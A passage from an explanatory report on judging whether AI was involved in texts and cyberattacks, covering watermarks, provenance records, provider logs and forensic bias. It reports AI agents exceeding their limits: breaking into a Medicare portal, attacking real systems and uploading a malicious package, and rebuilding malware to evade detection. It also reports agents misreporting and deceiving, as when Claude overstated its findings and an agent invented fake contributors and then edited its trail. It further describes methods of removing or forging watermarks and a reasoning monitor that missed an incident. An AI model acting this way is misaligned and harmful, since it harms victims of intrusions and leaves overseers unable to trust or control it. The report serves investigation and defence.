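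Evidence from outside the file was more persuasive. The beams and shelves in the video matched September 2025 footage of the café's interior, but that alone would prove little, since a generator can start from a real picture of a room. The café also posted its own pictures of the visit, which are better evidence because they did not come from Netanyahu's office. The Northwestern researchers found that a screen on the counter displayed a date in 2026, although sceptics had read it as 2024. Two days later, Netanyahu appeared in another video with the US ambassador.

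Hive's 96.9% score was not the probability that the video was fake. NewsGuard thinks a filter or light edit that blurred the background triggered the score, and WITNESS's experts thought the blur came from a phone's portrait mode. Hive flagged 4 of NewsGuard's 15 lightly enhanced photos. If it flags lightly edited real videos at the same rate, a flag would be only about four times (15/4) as likely for a fabricated video as for a lightly edited real one, even if Hive caught every fabrication. A simple test of the blur explanation would have been to film someone in the same café in portrait mode and run the video through Hive.

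## Watermarks and provenance records

A watermark is a trace that a model's developer deliberately puts in the model's output, unlike the accidental traces that detectors based on style or pixels look for. The developer keeps the key needed to find the watermark. Anyone with the key can calculate how often unmarked material would look marked by chance, instead of estimating the rate from test cases. Developers can also attach signed provenance records to files.

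### The green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced the best-known text watermark in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). A language model calculates the probability of each token from a score. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) describes how the watermark changes this at each position in the text:

1. The software uses the last few tokens and a secret key to set a random number generator.
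2. The generator selects a share of the vocabulary, γ, as "green". The remaining tokens are "red".
3. The software adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every green token.
4. The model picks a token using the adjusted scores.

Adding δ multiplies a green token's odds against any red token by e^δ, which is about 7.4 if δ is 2. If the model gave every token the same probability and γ was 0.25, a δ of 2 would raise the chance of picking a green token from 25% to about 71%. If only one token makes sense, the model picks it whatever its colour. Real text falls between these extremes.

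Anyone with the key can work out which tokens were green at each position and count how many the text contains. They don't need access to the model. In an unmarked text, the writer's choices have nothing to do with the key, so each token has a probability γ of being green. Counting green as 1 and red as 0, each token has a mean of γ and a variance of γ(1 − γ). For *T* independent tokens, the means and variances add up to γ*T* and *T*γ(1 − γ). The test takes the number of green tokens, *g*, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation:

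z = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

With 200 tokens and γ = 0.25, chance alone would produce about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1. A text with 90 green tokens has a z-score of 40/6.1, or about 6.5. If someone paraphrases it and only 65 green tokens remain, the z-score falls to about 2.4, and roughly 1 in 100 unmarked texts would score at least that high. A detector that required a z-score of 4, or about 75 green tokens, would miss the paraphrase.

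If 32.5% of the tokens stay green, as in this paraphrase, z grows with the square root of the text's length and reaches 4 at about 530 tokens. Much less text is enough under favourable settings. Kirchenbauer and colleagues got an average z above 5 from as few as 35 tokens when they had the model search for probable sequences instead of picking one token at a time.

### What the calculated error rate assumes

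If each token in an unmarked text independently has a 25% chance of being green, about one text in 1.5 billion will have 90 or more green tokens out of 200. No other method in this field comes with a false positive rate nearly as low. But nobody could confirm that rate by testing, and the assumptions behind it could be wrong even if the mathematics is sound. PCAST made the same point in its reply to the developer of the DNA software.

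The tokens may not be independent. If a contract repeats a clause ten times, the same tokens follow the same context each time and get the same colours, so the detector counts one coincidence ten times. Counting each combination of context and token only once avoids this. The problem is worse in a variant that uses the same green list for every token, which *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes. Under that scheme, a text about refrigerators will score high if "refrigerator" happens to be green.

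The probability calculated from z can also be inaccurate, because the usual method assumes a normal curve. For 90 green tokens it gives 1 in 31 billion, about 20 times too small, because the normal curve is a poor approximation that far from the mean. Making every green list exactly the same size can cause a further error, but *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports simulations in which this error almost disappears when the vocabulary is large compared with the text.

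The calculation also covers only one test of one text. An investigator who checks every paragraph of a book against several companies' keys and reports the highest score has had many chances of a false alarm. Finally, the calculation assumes that the words were chosen without the key, which is untrue if a person quoted a marked text or someone forged the mark.

None of this gives the share of marked texts that the detector misses. *BiMark* (2025) explains that this share depends on how much choice the model had over its words.

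### SynthID-Text

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). Unlike a green-list watermark, which raises the probability of some words, SynthID-Text keeps the model's probabilities, averaged over many contexts. It changes only the source of the randomness used to pick a word.

It does this with a kind of tournament. Suppose "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely to come next. In a tournament with one round, the software draws two candidates using the model's probabilities. Half the time it draws the same word twice, and that word wins. Otherwise, the key and the preceding words determine the winner. If they favour "grey" in this context, "grey" has a 75% chance of appearing (25% from being drawn twice and 50% from winning). In other contexts they favour "overcast", so over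 many contexts the two words come up equally often. Someone with the key can check whether a text contains the favoured words more often than expected by chance, and more rounds make the pattern stronger.

If the model gives one word a 99% probability of coming next, the two candidates will differ only about 2% of the time, so the key rarely affects which word is chosen. Anthropic therefore warns that the watermark is weaker in factual passages, short texts and code.

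The published results that Anthropic cites are about whether watermarking makes writing worse. Google served a watermarked model to some users of its chatbot Gemini and found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. Anthropic's explanation doesn't give error rates for detecting watermarks.

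Outsiders have had trouble even confirming that the watermark is there. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to detect Claude's watermark without the key. He asked the model to choose among four fruits after different strings of digits, and checked whether its preferences changed with the digits. He found no sign of a watermark in any of ten configurations, although Anthropic states that the model, Claude Fable 5.1, is watermarked. The same test had worked on a small model that he watermarked himself.

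One possible reason is that SynthID-Text doesn't mark a word when the preceding words have already occurred in the text. If Anthropic's software counts the prompt as part of the text, copying digits from the prompt would turn off the mark where the test measured it. A redesigned test found a shift in Fable that two unmarked Claude models lacked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused some digits more than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules fixed in advance. An unmarked model from another developer also showed an equally large shift. The best evidence came later, when Anthropic began marking the other two Claude models and one of them developed a similar shift. Failing to find a watermark without the key is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't have one.

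### Removing a mark

Paraphrasing weakens text watermarks but often leaves fragments of the original wording. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks*, marked text was still detectable after people had thoroughly rewritten it, but detection took 800 tokens on average at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Few ransom notes or phishing emails are that long. *MarkSec* (2026) found that removal methods that used the watermark's hidden rule often came close to the best general rewriting methods but didn't preserve quality as well. Someone who wants to remove a watermark may therefore gain little from learning how it works.

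Image watermarks spread a faint pattern across the pixels. Some survive ordinary cropping and compression, but they can be much weaker against software that redraws the image with a generative model. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2023 that redrawing removed between 93% and 99% of the marks made by a scheme called RivaGAN, while conventional distortions removed no more than 3%. RivaGAN is an older scheme, so the result can't be applied directly to the marks that large companies use now.

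*Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) argues that the problem is general. An attacker starts with a watermarked answer and makes small random changes, keeping only those that preserve its quality. After enough changes, the result is practically a random pick from all good answers to the prompt. A watermark with a low false positive rate can cover only a small share of those answers, because otherwise it would flag too many that the model didn't write. The attacker therefore almost certainly ends up with an unmarked answer. The attacker doesn't need the watermark key, and the argument applies to images as well as text.

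The proof assumes that the attacker can judge quality and make changes that usually preserve it. It also assumes that these changes can lead from any good answer to any other in a practical number of steps. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) tested these assumptions on text and found that the changes moved slowly through the possible answers and that software often misjudged quality. The attack removed the watermark 26% of the time, or 10% when people checked that the text was still good. So the theorem rules out a watermark that nobody can ever remove, but it doesn't show that removal is easy. Replacing every word also removes the watermark, although Anthropic points out that it's then debatable whether the text is still AI-generated.

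### Forging a mark

Spoofing is the opposite failure, in which material carries the mark of a model that didn't produce it. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024) showed that an outsider could learn enough about several green-list watermarks to imitate them, at a one-time cost of less than $50 per scheme. Against a variant designed to be harder to steal, more than 80% of the forgeries succeeded, compared with less than 25% for earlier methods. *MarkSec* tested the same idea on a small scale. As a control, it also generated text without the stolen information, and this never triggered the detector, so the successful forgeries can't be explained by a detector that flags everything.

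These experiments attacked green-list schemes, and Claude's watermark may be harder or easier to imitate. But a mark can mislead without anyone forging it. If someone changes only the few words that matter in a marked text, most of the mark survives, and the detector will still link the altered text to the model. Readers can also draw the wrong conclusion from a genuine mark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press releases drafted by people could carry a mark because Claude had cleaned up or translated them. Anthropic says that light proofreading usually leaves too few of Claude's words to detect. But a translation is fully marked because Claude chooses every word.

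Spoofing a mark is much more serious for an accusation than removing one, because a forged mark gives investigators evidence that looks almost conclusive but points to the wrong source, like the planted record in Olympic Destroyer. When a mark is removed, investigators lose one piece of evidence and have to rely on the others.

Forgery also makes the calculated error rate nearly irrelevant:

false positive rate ≈ rate of chance matches + rate of forged or copied marks

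Suppose one innocent text in a billion carries a convincing watermark by chance, but one in 10,000 carries a forged or copied one. The false positive rate is then about one in 10,000, and a better statistical test can't reduce it. The rate could be much higher among disputed texts, because people forge watermarks to cause disputes. An expert who testifies to "one in a billion" is leaving out the forged and copied watermarks.

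### Signed provenance records

A provenance record relies on a cryptographic signature rather than statistics. The most widely used standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls its records Content Credentials. A credential contains a hash of the file's contents and statements about the file, such as which program made it and what edits followed. The software that creates the credential signs all of this with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

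A valid signature on a provenance record shows that whoever held the private key made the record's statements about this exact file, and that nobody has altered the file or the statements since. It doesn't show that the statements are true or complete. For example, a camera that signs its photos will also sign a photo of an AI image on a screen.

The statements may also be vague. Anthropic's free public tool *Check if a file was made with Claude* looks for Claude's credentials. A positive result means Claude "may have made or processed the file", which could include converting a person's own file to another format. The credential doesn't identify the user.

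A missing credential proves very little. Taking a screenshot or saving a file in another format can remove the credential, and many cameras and programs never add one. A credential that no longer matches its file shows that the file changed, but the change could be anything from an added caption to a replaced face.

Anyone can delete a signature, though forging one without the private key is very hard. A watermark is harder to delete because it's part of the content, but an outsider may learn to imitate it. Using both makes sense for images, and a file in which they conflict deserves a closer look.

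### What a mark is worth, and what its absence is worth

The value of a result depends on whether the claim is about one company's model or about AI in general. Suppose a company's detector finds the mark in 80% of the texts that its model wrote or reworked, and in 1 in 10,000 other texts. Suppose also that this model accounts for 30% of all AI-involved texts. The detector will then find the mark in 0.30 × 0.80, or 24%, of AI-involved texts. These figures are invented, but they give a likelihood ratio for each result:

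| Claim | Mark found | No mark found |
|---|---:|---:|
| This company's model was involved | 0.80 / 0.0001 = 8,000 | 0.20 / 0.9999 = 0.2 |
| Some AI model was involved | 0.24 / 0.0001 = 2,400 | 0.76 / 0.9999 = 0.76 |

If the probability of AI involvement was 50% beforehand, finding the mark raises it to more than 99.9%. Finding no mark lowers it only to 43%, because most AI text in this example comes from models that have no mark or whose marks the detector can't read. The mark is evidence this strong only if the company keeps its key secret and forgeries are rare.

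The watermark is weak evidence of what kind of contribution Claude made. If a translation is about as likely to carry it as an original composition, the likelihood ratio between "Claude wrote this" and "Claude translated this" is close to 1.

A missing watermark means little, in large part because people can download open-weight models and run them on their own machines. The software that picks each token usually adds the watermark, and anyone who runs the model themselves controls that software. In the campaign whose logs an attacker accidentally exposed, the agent used DeepSeek, an open-weight model.

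### Who adds marks in late 2026

Large companies now mark much more of their output than they did a year ago. By early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 Claude models with text watermarks. The watermark may be unreliable on six of the older models if the user changes the settings that control how the model picks words. Generated files get Content Credentials, but Anthropic doesn't describe any watermark for images, so a screenshot of a generated image may carry no mark.

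The date of a text matters as well. Desyatirikov notes that Anthropic listed Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 as unmarked on 23 September and as marked by 8 November. An investigator who used the later list to assess a Haiku text from September could wrongly conclude from the missing watermark that Haiku didn't write it.

The public can check files for Claude's credentials, but Anthropic restricts its text detector to some business customers and approved users such as regulators, police, journalists and researchers. OpenAI has a public tool that checks images for C2PA credentials and for SynthID, Google's watermark. According to TechYes, the tool covered only images from OpenAI's products at launch, and OpenAI rightly said it wouldn't draw a definite conclusion if the tool found neither signal.

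Restricting access to a detector makes it harder for attackers to test their forgeries, but also for outsiders to measure its error rates. Researchers with approved access could run Anthropic's text detector on a large collection of writing from before 2022 and count the false alarms. This could show if the real rate was closer to one in a thousand, though it couldn't confirm a rate of one in a billion.

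### What European law requires

Much of this marking is a response to Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of generative AI to mark audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read, and to make the output detectable as AI-made. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but the requirement has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the Commission, systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

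Under the code, images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs need both signed metadata and a hidden watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark. Text under 200 tokens, or about 150 words, is exempt, and many phishing emails will be shorter than that. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that the code's drafters discussed this threshold with major providers, and that one of the drafting chairs thinks watermarking harms quality only in very short texts.

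Companies that sign the code must also offer free detection, although they may limit text detection to verified experts because it is less reliable. Users can get a signed copy of the result on request, with a timestamp and a hash of the content, which would help a court establish exactly what someone tested. Companies must measure error rates on their own marked output and on other material, and their tests must cover changes such as paraphrasing and attempts to copy a mark. This is close to what PCAST wanted, except that companies may test their own systems. The code doesn't set a maximum error rate or clearly require companies to publish the results.

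For now, an investigator who doesn't know which model to suspect may have to try one company's detector after another. Ten detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, would together have about a 1% chance of wrongly flagging an unmarked text. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, for example through a public signal in the content that indicates which detector to use. That would reduce the number of unnecessary tests.

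About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. DeepSeek, xAI and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, aren't on the European Commission's published list. The legal duty can still apply to companies that haven't signed, and they have to show another way that they comply.

The law's marking duty doesn't cover most of the evidence from cyberattacks. In guidelines published in July, the European Commission (2026) excluded source code and scripts, and said that comments may also be excluded if they are an integral part of the code. The duty also doesn't cover an AI agent's web requests and browser actions, or messages that only machines read. So even if every provider complied, a malicious PowerShell script or the log of an agent's intrusion might contain no mark.

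Some companies watermark more than the law requires. The guidelines treat translation and grammar correction as exempt, yet Claude's translations carry the watermark. Anthropic also watermarks code where the model has a free choice of words, which is mostly in the comments. Analysts relied heavily on comments when they attributed Slopoly and the "FULLY FIXED" script to AI. If a watermarked model wrote enough comments like those, its developer could check the analysts' judgment by looking for the watermark instead of relying on style.

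## Records held by AI companies

A company that logs its models' output can recognise it without a watermark. When someone uses a model through the company's own service, every prompt and reply passes through its servers, where the company can record it with the account and the time. If the model uses tools, the records can also include its tool calls, which are requests to run a command or open a web page, and their results.

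These logs could settle questions that Sysdig and Bitdefender had to answer from the delays between commands. An agent leaves a long run of tool calls and results with hardly any typed messages, while someone consulting a chatbot pastes in error messages and asks for the next step. The logs could also show whether someone had asked a model for the Slopoly script.

### From a log entry to a victim

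A log covers only what passed between the user and the model. To show that the model contributed to an attack on a particular victim, an investigator has to connect the log to other evidence.

| Connection | What to compare | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model to file | The model's reply and the file on the victim's machine | The user pasted in a file that already existed |
| Command to victim | Tool calls and the victim's own logs | The target was a practice system, or the victim kept no logs |
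| Session to infrastructure | Server addresses in the prompts and in the attack | Several groups used the same server |
| Account to person | Payments, login addresses, language | Someone stole or resold the account |

A long script that appears word for word in both the company's logs and the attack is close to conclusive evidence that AI was involved, provided that it appears in the model's reply and dates from before the attack. Both conditions matter because defenders also paste malware into chatbots to find out what it does. If the attacker compiled the code, the texts won't match, and the investigator would have to compile the logged code the same way and compare the results.

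Matching times is less reliable when there are only a few events. Suppose unrelated scanners send a server similar requests at random, about once a minute. The chance that at least one arrives within 5 seconds of a logged tool call is:

1 − e^(−10/60) ≈ 0.15

One match is therefore weak evidence, but if ten tool calls all have a match and the matches are independent, the chance of a coincidence is less than 1 in 100 million. The matches may not be independent if a scanner runs at regular intervals, and a clock that is off by a minute could hide every true match.

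The provider may also be unable to tell an attack on a real target from an exercise, since both appear in its records as commands and replies. Attackers exploit this by claiming to be security testers.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

The best-known claim based on provider records is in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, had used its programming agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations and had broken into a handful of them. People chose the targets, and Claude then searched networks, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

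Anthropic based the estimate on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and "activity patterns". At its peak, the group made thousands of requests, several per second. That is very good evidence that nobody was typing each one, but it isn't enough to calculate a percentage, which requires a unit of work that Anthropic didn't specify.

Claude's share of the work depends heavily on how it is measured. In one example in the report, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and a person for 2 to 10 minutes. In another, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and a person for 5 to 20 minutes. Claude's share of the time was therefore between 86% and 99%. Its share of the important decisions would be much lower, because people approved the move to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic also saw only what happened in Claude, so the total could leave out work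 that people did elsewhere, such as building the attack framework.

Far more data went into Claude than text came out, and Anthropic also took this as confirmation that Claude was analysing stolen information rather than writing explanations for people to review. This argument is weak, because someone who pasted in long files and asked for short summaries would produce the same imbalance.

Security researchers justifiably complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, such as server addresses and file hashes, which defenders can look for in their own systems. Anthropic also published no prompts, named no victims and gave no evidence that the group worked for China. File hashes might have been of little use, since the attackers relied mostly on publicly available tools, but server addresses would have let other organisations check whether the same group had targeted them.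 The organisations that Anthropic notified could compare its account with their own logs, but the public couldn't.

The logs also contained false statements. Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, so counting its reported successes would have overcounted the break-ins. Anthropic said it had validated the handful of break-ins it reported, but didn't say how. Its investigators also used Claude extensively to analyse the data, and the report doesn't describe how they checked that work.

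I see little reason to doubt that the group used Claude in an agentic loop, which Anthropic could observe directly. But outsiders have to take the percentage and the link to the Chinese state on trust.

### Midnight Blizzard's malware

Anthropic published much more in September 2026. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an espionage group that attacked Ukrainian and European targets and used AI at every stage, from finding targets to organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents modified and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it. Anthropic named the malware and published indicators. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, contrasts this disclosure with similar reports from OpenAI, but notes that Anthropic gave no figures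 for the overall scale of misuse.

Anthropic cautiously called its attribution "consistent with public reporting" that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western intelligence agencies consider part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. In July, Microsoft had published a report on how the group infected guests' devices through hotel Wi-Fi, and according to Martin, the report linked that activity to a branch of Midnight Blizzard. If Anthropic relied on Microsoft to identify the group, the two companies' attributions count as one piece of evidence. Anthropic's own contribution includes the Russian-speaking operator's handle, "JackPoterz", and a list of more than 20 targeted organisations. The list includes organisations that appeared only in the group's plans, so it isn't a count of victims.

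The security company ReversingLabs identified some of the malware weeks before Anthropic's report. Within 25 days it received five builds of a stager, a small program that fetches the rest of the malware. Each build had a different hash, but fuzzy hashing, which measures how similar files are, grouped them into two variants. This fits Anthropic's description of the malware being rebuilt, but ReversingLabs wrote that its data "cannot show whether AI produced it".

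That conclusion is correct, and more careful than the one Unit 42 drew from FunkSec's seven builds in six days. The files alone showed that the program was malicious, but the evidence of AI use came from Anthropic.

If an organisation finds a file from the published indicators on its network, it has good evidence of an attack by this group, but no new evidence about whether Claude rebuilt the file. Outsiders could check that only if Anthropic published some of the code that Claude wrote, together with the malware that contained it.

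### The Medicare portal

When an AI developer's own agent attacks someone, the developer can know for certain that AI was involved, and the victim's evidence can be compared with that known answer.

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach.

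According to the email, the agent had found that it could run commands on the server through the portal's public interface without logging in, and had then read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. These details gave the agency something specific to check, and by 15 September its staff had confirmed that the vulnerability existed. This showed that the attack was possible, but to confirm that it had happened, they would have needed the server's logs from 19 June or the test file.

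The agency might never have investigated without OpenAI's records. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). If staff had noticed the strange requests, they could have worked out what the intruder did and perhaps traced an internet address, but they could not have learned that the intruder had been assigned to research medical spending. A criminal testing the server for weaknesses could have left the same requests and test file.

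OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, but its logs may contain only what the agent's tools returned to the model. If an agent runs a script that saves data without displaying it, the log may show the script but not the data. The server's record of how much data it sent out would be an independent check.

### Fake contributors on GitHub

A month later the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it was running a hacking exercise with internet access and without the developers' misuse filters. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. An agent had submitted malicious code to a public project on GitHub, then invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer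 refused.

AISI had its own transcripts of the agents' sessions, so it didn't depend on the AI companies to find out what had happened. It reviewed all 122 runs of the exercise and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

The maintainer could see only the code and the accounts arguing for it. GitHub might have linked the accounts through their timing or their use of Tor, but one person with several accounts could leave the same traces. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A clue more suggestive of AI was that one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Some later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. To an outsider, that would probably have looked like one attacker returning, but the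 transcripts showed separate runs.

Researchers who have only public traces face the same difficulty. Fortune (2026) reports that the Nightingale collective attributed more than 15,000 edits on a German programming wiki to AI agents that were exchanging tips on cheating and hacking. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OAIResearchMar26. Like the "deepseek_" filenames in Arctic Wolf's collection, these names are useful evidence, but anyone could have chosen them. OpenAI's logs could show which accounts its agents had used.

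Even complete transcripts are weak evidence of why a model did something, though they are much better evidence of which commands it issued. In July Anthropic reported that its models had attacked real systems during tests, apparently because they believed the systems were simulated. It based this explanation on the models' written reasoning, and later said that it should not have made such a strong claim. When its researchers edited a transcript to make the signs of a real target clearer, Mythos 5 usually continued the attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

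### Missing and misleading records

Each company has records only of how its own models are used. Google could say that Gemini was probably not used for the zero-day exploit, but it couldn't search another company's logs. An attacker who divides the work between two services leaves each company with records of only part of it, and one who runs an open-weight model locally leaves no provider records.

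Stolen access creates a greater risk of false accusation, because the records exist but identify the wrong person. An API key identifies the customer who pays for it. Anthropic describes a hacktivist who used only stolen keys for a month, with software that switched between them and blended the attacks into the owners' normal traffic. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack others. An investigator who looked only at the account could have accused the victim of those attacks.

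Resellers can also mislead attackers about which model they are using. One group sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. A criminal who bought that access could honestly confess to using Claude, yet Anthropic would find no record of the session.

Companies also delete logs after a period that varies by product and contract. If OpenAI had kept its agents' records for only 30 days, it could not have found any from 19 June in August. A victim's own logs may expire before the provider's, leaving nothing to compare the provider's account with.

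### Searching the records

Companies can also miss evidence in their own records. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had attacked real systems during tests. It found three incidents and missed a fourth. It then searched 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those in the second. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

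The number of transcripts covered is reassuring, but the search's sensitivity is less so. The search found all four known incidents, but by the formula for tests with no errors, a result based on four cases means it could still miss up to 53% of incidents. Anthropic also designed the search after learning about those four, so they weren't a fair test. Another Anthropic experiment gives a specific reason for concern. Software that monitors the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it too treated the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation as true.

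OpenAI has had similar trouble. One of its agents spent days breaking into the AI company Hugging Face. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the investigation said OpenAI noticed the intrusion only well after the threat had been contained. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, Information Age reports. A company's statement that it has found no sign of its model in an attack is therefore weak evidence unless the company explains how it searched.

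### What companies choose to disclose

Reporting a foiled spy operation makes an AI company look vigilant and its model look powerful, which gives the company reason to publish and perhaps to exaggerate. Fear of bad press may also discourage a company from publishing. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, warned that some coverage would blame Claude without mentioning that the public knew of the misuse only because Anthropic had investigated it. In a post quoted by Martin, he said companies will stop disclosing misuse if nobody rewards or requires it.

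Companies have even less incentive to disclose an attack by their own agent. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI had delayed disclosure because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. That may be true, but the agency could have started checking its server in August with much less information than it eventually received. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of disclosure inadequate.

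Published cases are a poor basis for estimating how common AI-run attacks are. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable ones and not typical. Its earlier comparison of attackers' techniques used a broader set, the 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse in a year, but even that set includes only the users it caught.

### Letting outsiders check

The website AI Investigations, which collects resources for people who investigate AI incidents, noted in June 2026 that such investigations had no established methodology or shared standard of evidence. A few kinds of outside checking exist.

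If a provider gives victims exact times, addresses and commands, they can compare its account with their own logs. This is the most direct check on whether an attack happened, and the provider doesn't have to publish anything. Publishing a transcript lets anyone examine what the model did. Anthropic released the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, in which the model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library and 15 systems installed it. Readers can check Anthropic's description against the transcript, but they can't tell whether other transcripts would give a different impression.

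Independent investigators can look for those. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to its staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, initially for eight weeks. Anthropic discovered the transcripts behind the fourth incident while gathering material for METR, before the investigation had begun. AISI also planned to have METR review its incident. Neither arrangement covers misuse by customers, such as the two espionage campaigns, where privacy makes it harder to share records. An investigator could still examine a sample under a confidentiality agreement and report whether it supported the company's claims.

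Governments could require companies to report incidents. PM&C recommended considering this, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome it. But companies can report only the incidents they find. METR or another outside group could measure how many a company misses by staging intrusions on practice systems, mixing the transcripts in with ordinary ones, and counting how many the company's search catches.

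## Testing examiners blind and stating their confidence

Staged cases could also measure how well analysts judge evidence of AI. When a security company attributes a script or an intrusion to AI, an analyst has usually interpreted ambiguous evidence, and the analyst's expectations can affect the conclusion.

### What examiners expect to find

After an FBI examiner wrongly matched Brandon Mayfield to a print from the Madrid bombing, two colleagues and a court-appointed expert agreed with the match. The Justice Department's inspector general found that the examiners had partly reasoned backwards, finding details in the blurred Madrid print after seeing them in Mayfield's clear one. The colleagues who checked the match also knew the first examiner's conclusion. The Spanish police reported that the prints didn't match, but the FBI stood by its conclusion until the Spanish police identified another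 man.

Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* describes how Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror tested the effect of expectations on digital forensic examiners, who recover and interpret evidence from computers and phones. The researchers gave 53 examiners from eight countries the same computer files, from a case about leaked confidential information. A control group was told only what the case was about. Each of the other examiners also received a hint that the suspect was innocent, a weak hint of guilt (the suspect had sided with the workers in a wage dispute) or a strong one (the suspect had confessed). The researchers then counted how many of 11 chosen traces, such as emails, chats and documents, each examiner found.

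Examiners who expected innocence found the fewest traces, and those with the weak hint of guilt found the most. The confession made little difference compared with the control group, perhaps because examiners saw less need to keep looking. Each of the four groups had only about 13 examiners, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

The examiners also disagreed. None found all 11 traces and about a quarter found four or fewer, although none of the traces was complex. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and anything below 0.667 is inadequate, examiners given the same information scored at most 0.51. Withholding the hints would therefore remove one source of error but leave a lot of disagreement. According to Criminal Legal News, the examiners weren't allowed to consult colleagues, so a laboratory that reviews its findings might do better. The Mayfield case suggests that the reviewer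 shouldn't know the first examiner's conclusion.

Analysts who investigate possible AI attacks have strong incentives to conclude that AI was involved. Sysdig announced what it called the first ransomware attack by an AI agent, Google the first zero-day exploit developed with AI, and Anthropic the first AI-orchestrated espionage campaign. These claims attract attention that an analyst doesn't get for deciding that a person wrote an ordinary script. Many analysts also work for companies that sell defences against AI attacks.

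Sunde and Dror recommend giving examiners only the information relevant to their task. Hiding an employer's interests is harder, but RAND, a research organisation, has studied expert witnesses who did not know whether the prosecution or the defence was hiring them. A security company could similarly send a log to outside analysts without revealing its own conclusion.

### Why examiners do better on tests they recognise

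Accredited forensic laboratories have to test their examiners, but the examiners usually know they are taking a test. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) said this was true of every crime laboratory in the country before the center introduced its own blind tests.

*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) explains that examiners can recognise these tests by their unusual packaging and paperwork. An examiner who recognises a test may work more carefully than usual. The paper cites a 1977 national study in which laboratories made more false positives and more false negatives on samples disguised as routine work than on open tests.

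Open tests may also be too easy. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) notes that the agreed answer is usually a match or an exclusion, so examiners get little practice with marks too poor to support either.

An open test of AI attribution would have both problems. Analysts who knew that some of the scripts were human-made would look for signs of a human author, which they might not do with a customer's file.

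### Houston's hidden test cases

Houston's laboratory, which mainly serves the city's police, began inserting fake cases into its ordinary work in 2015. The process has four steps:

1. Staff from a separate quality division invent a suspect, an address and an offence, and obtain a police case number.
2. They prepare evidence with a known answer. They may buy blood with a measured alcohol content, handle a crowbar to leave fingerprints, or fire a gun that the police are about to destroy.
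3. They package the evidence as a police officer would and deliver it to the police property room.
4. They request an analysis in the name of an officer who has agreed to this.

The staff also keep the fake evidence from contaminating real investigations. For example, they registered volunteers' fingerprints under false names in the local database, and the fake cases involve only offences for which examiners don't search the state and national databases.

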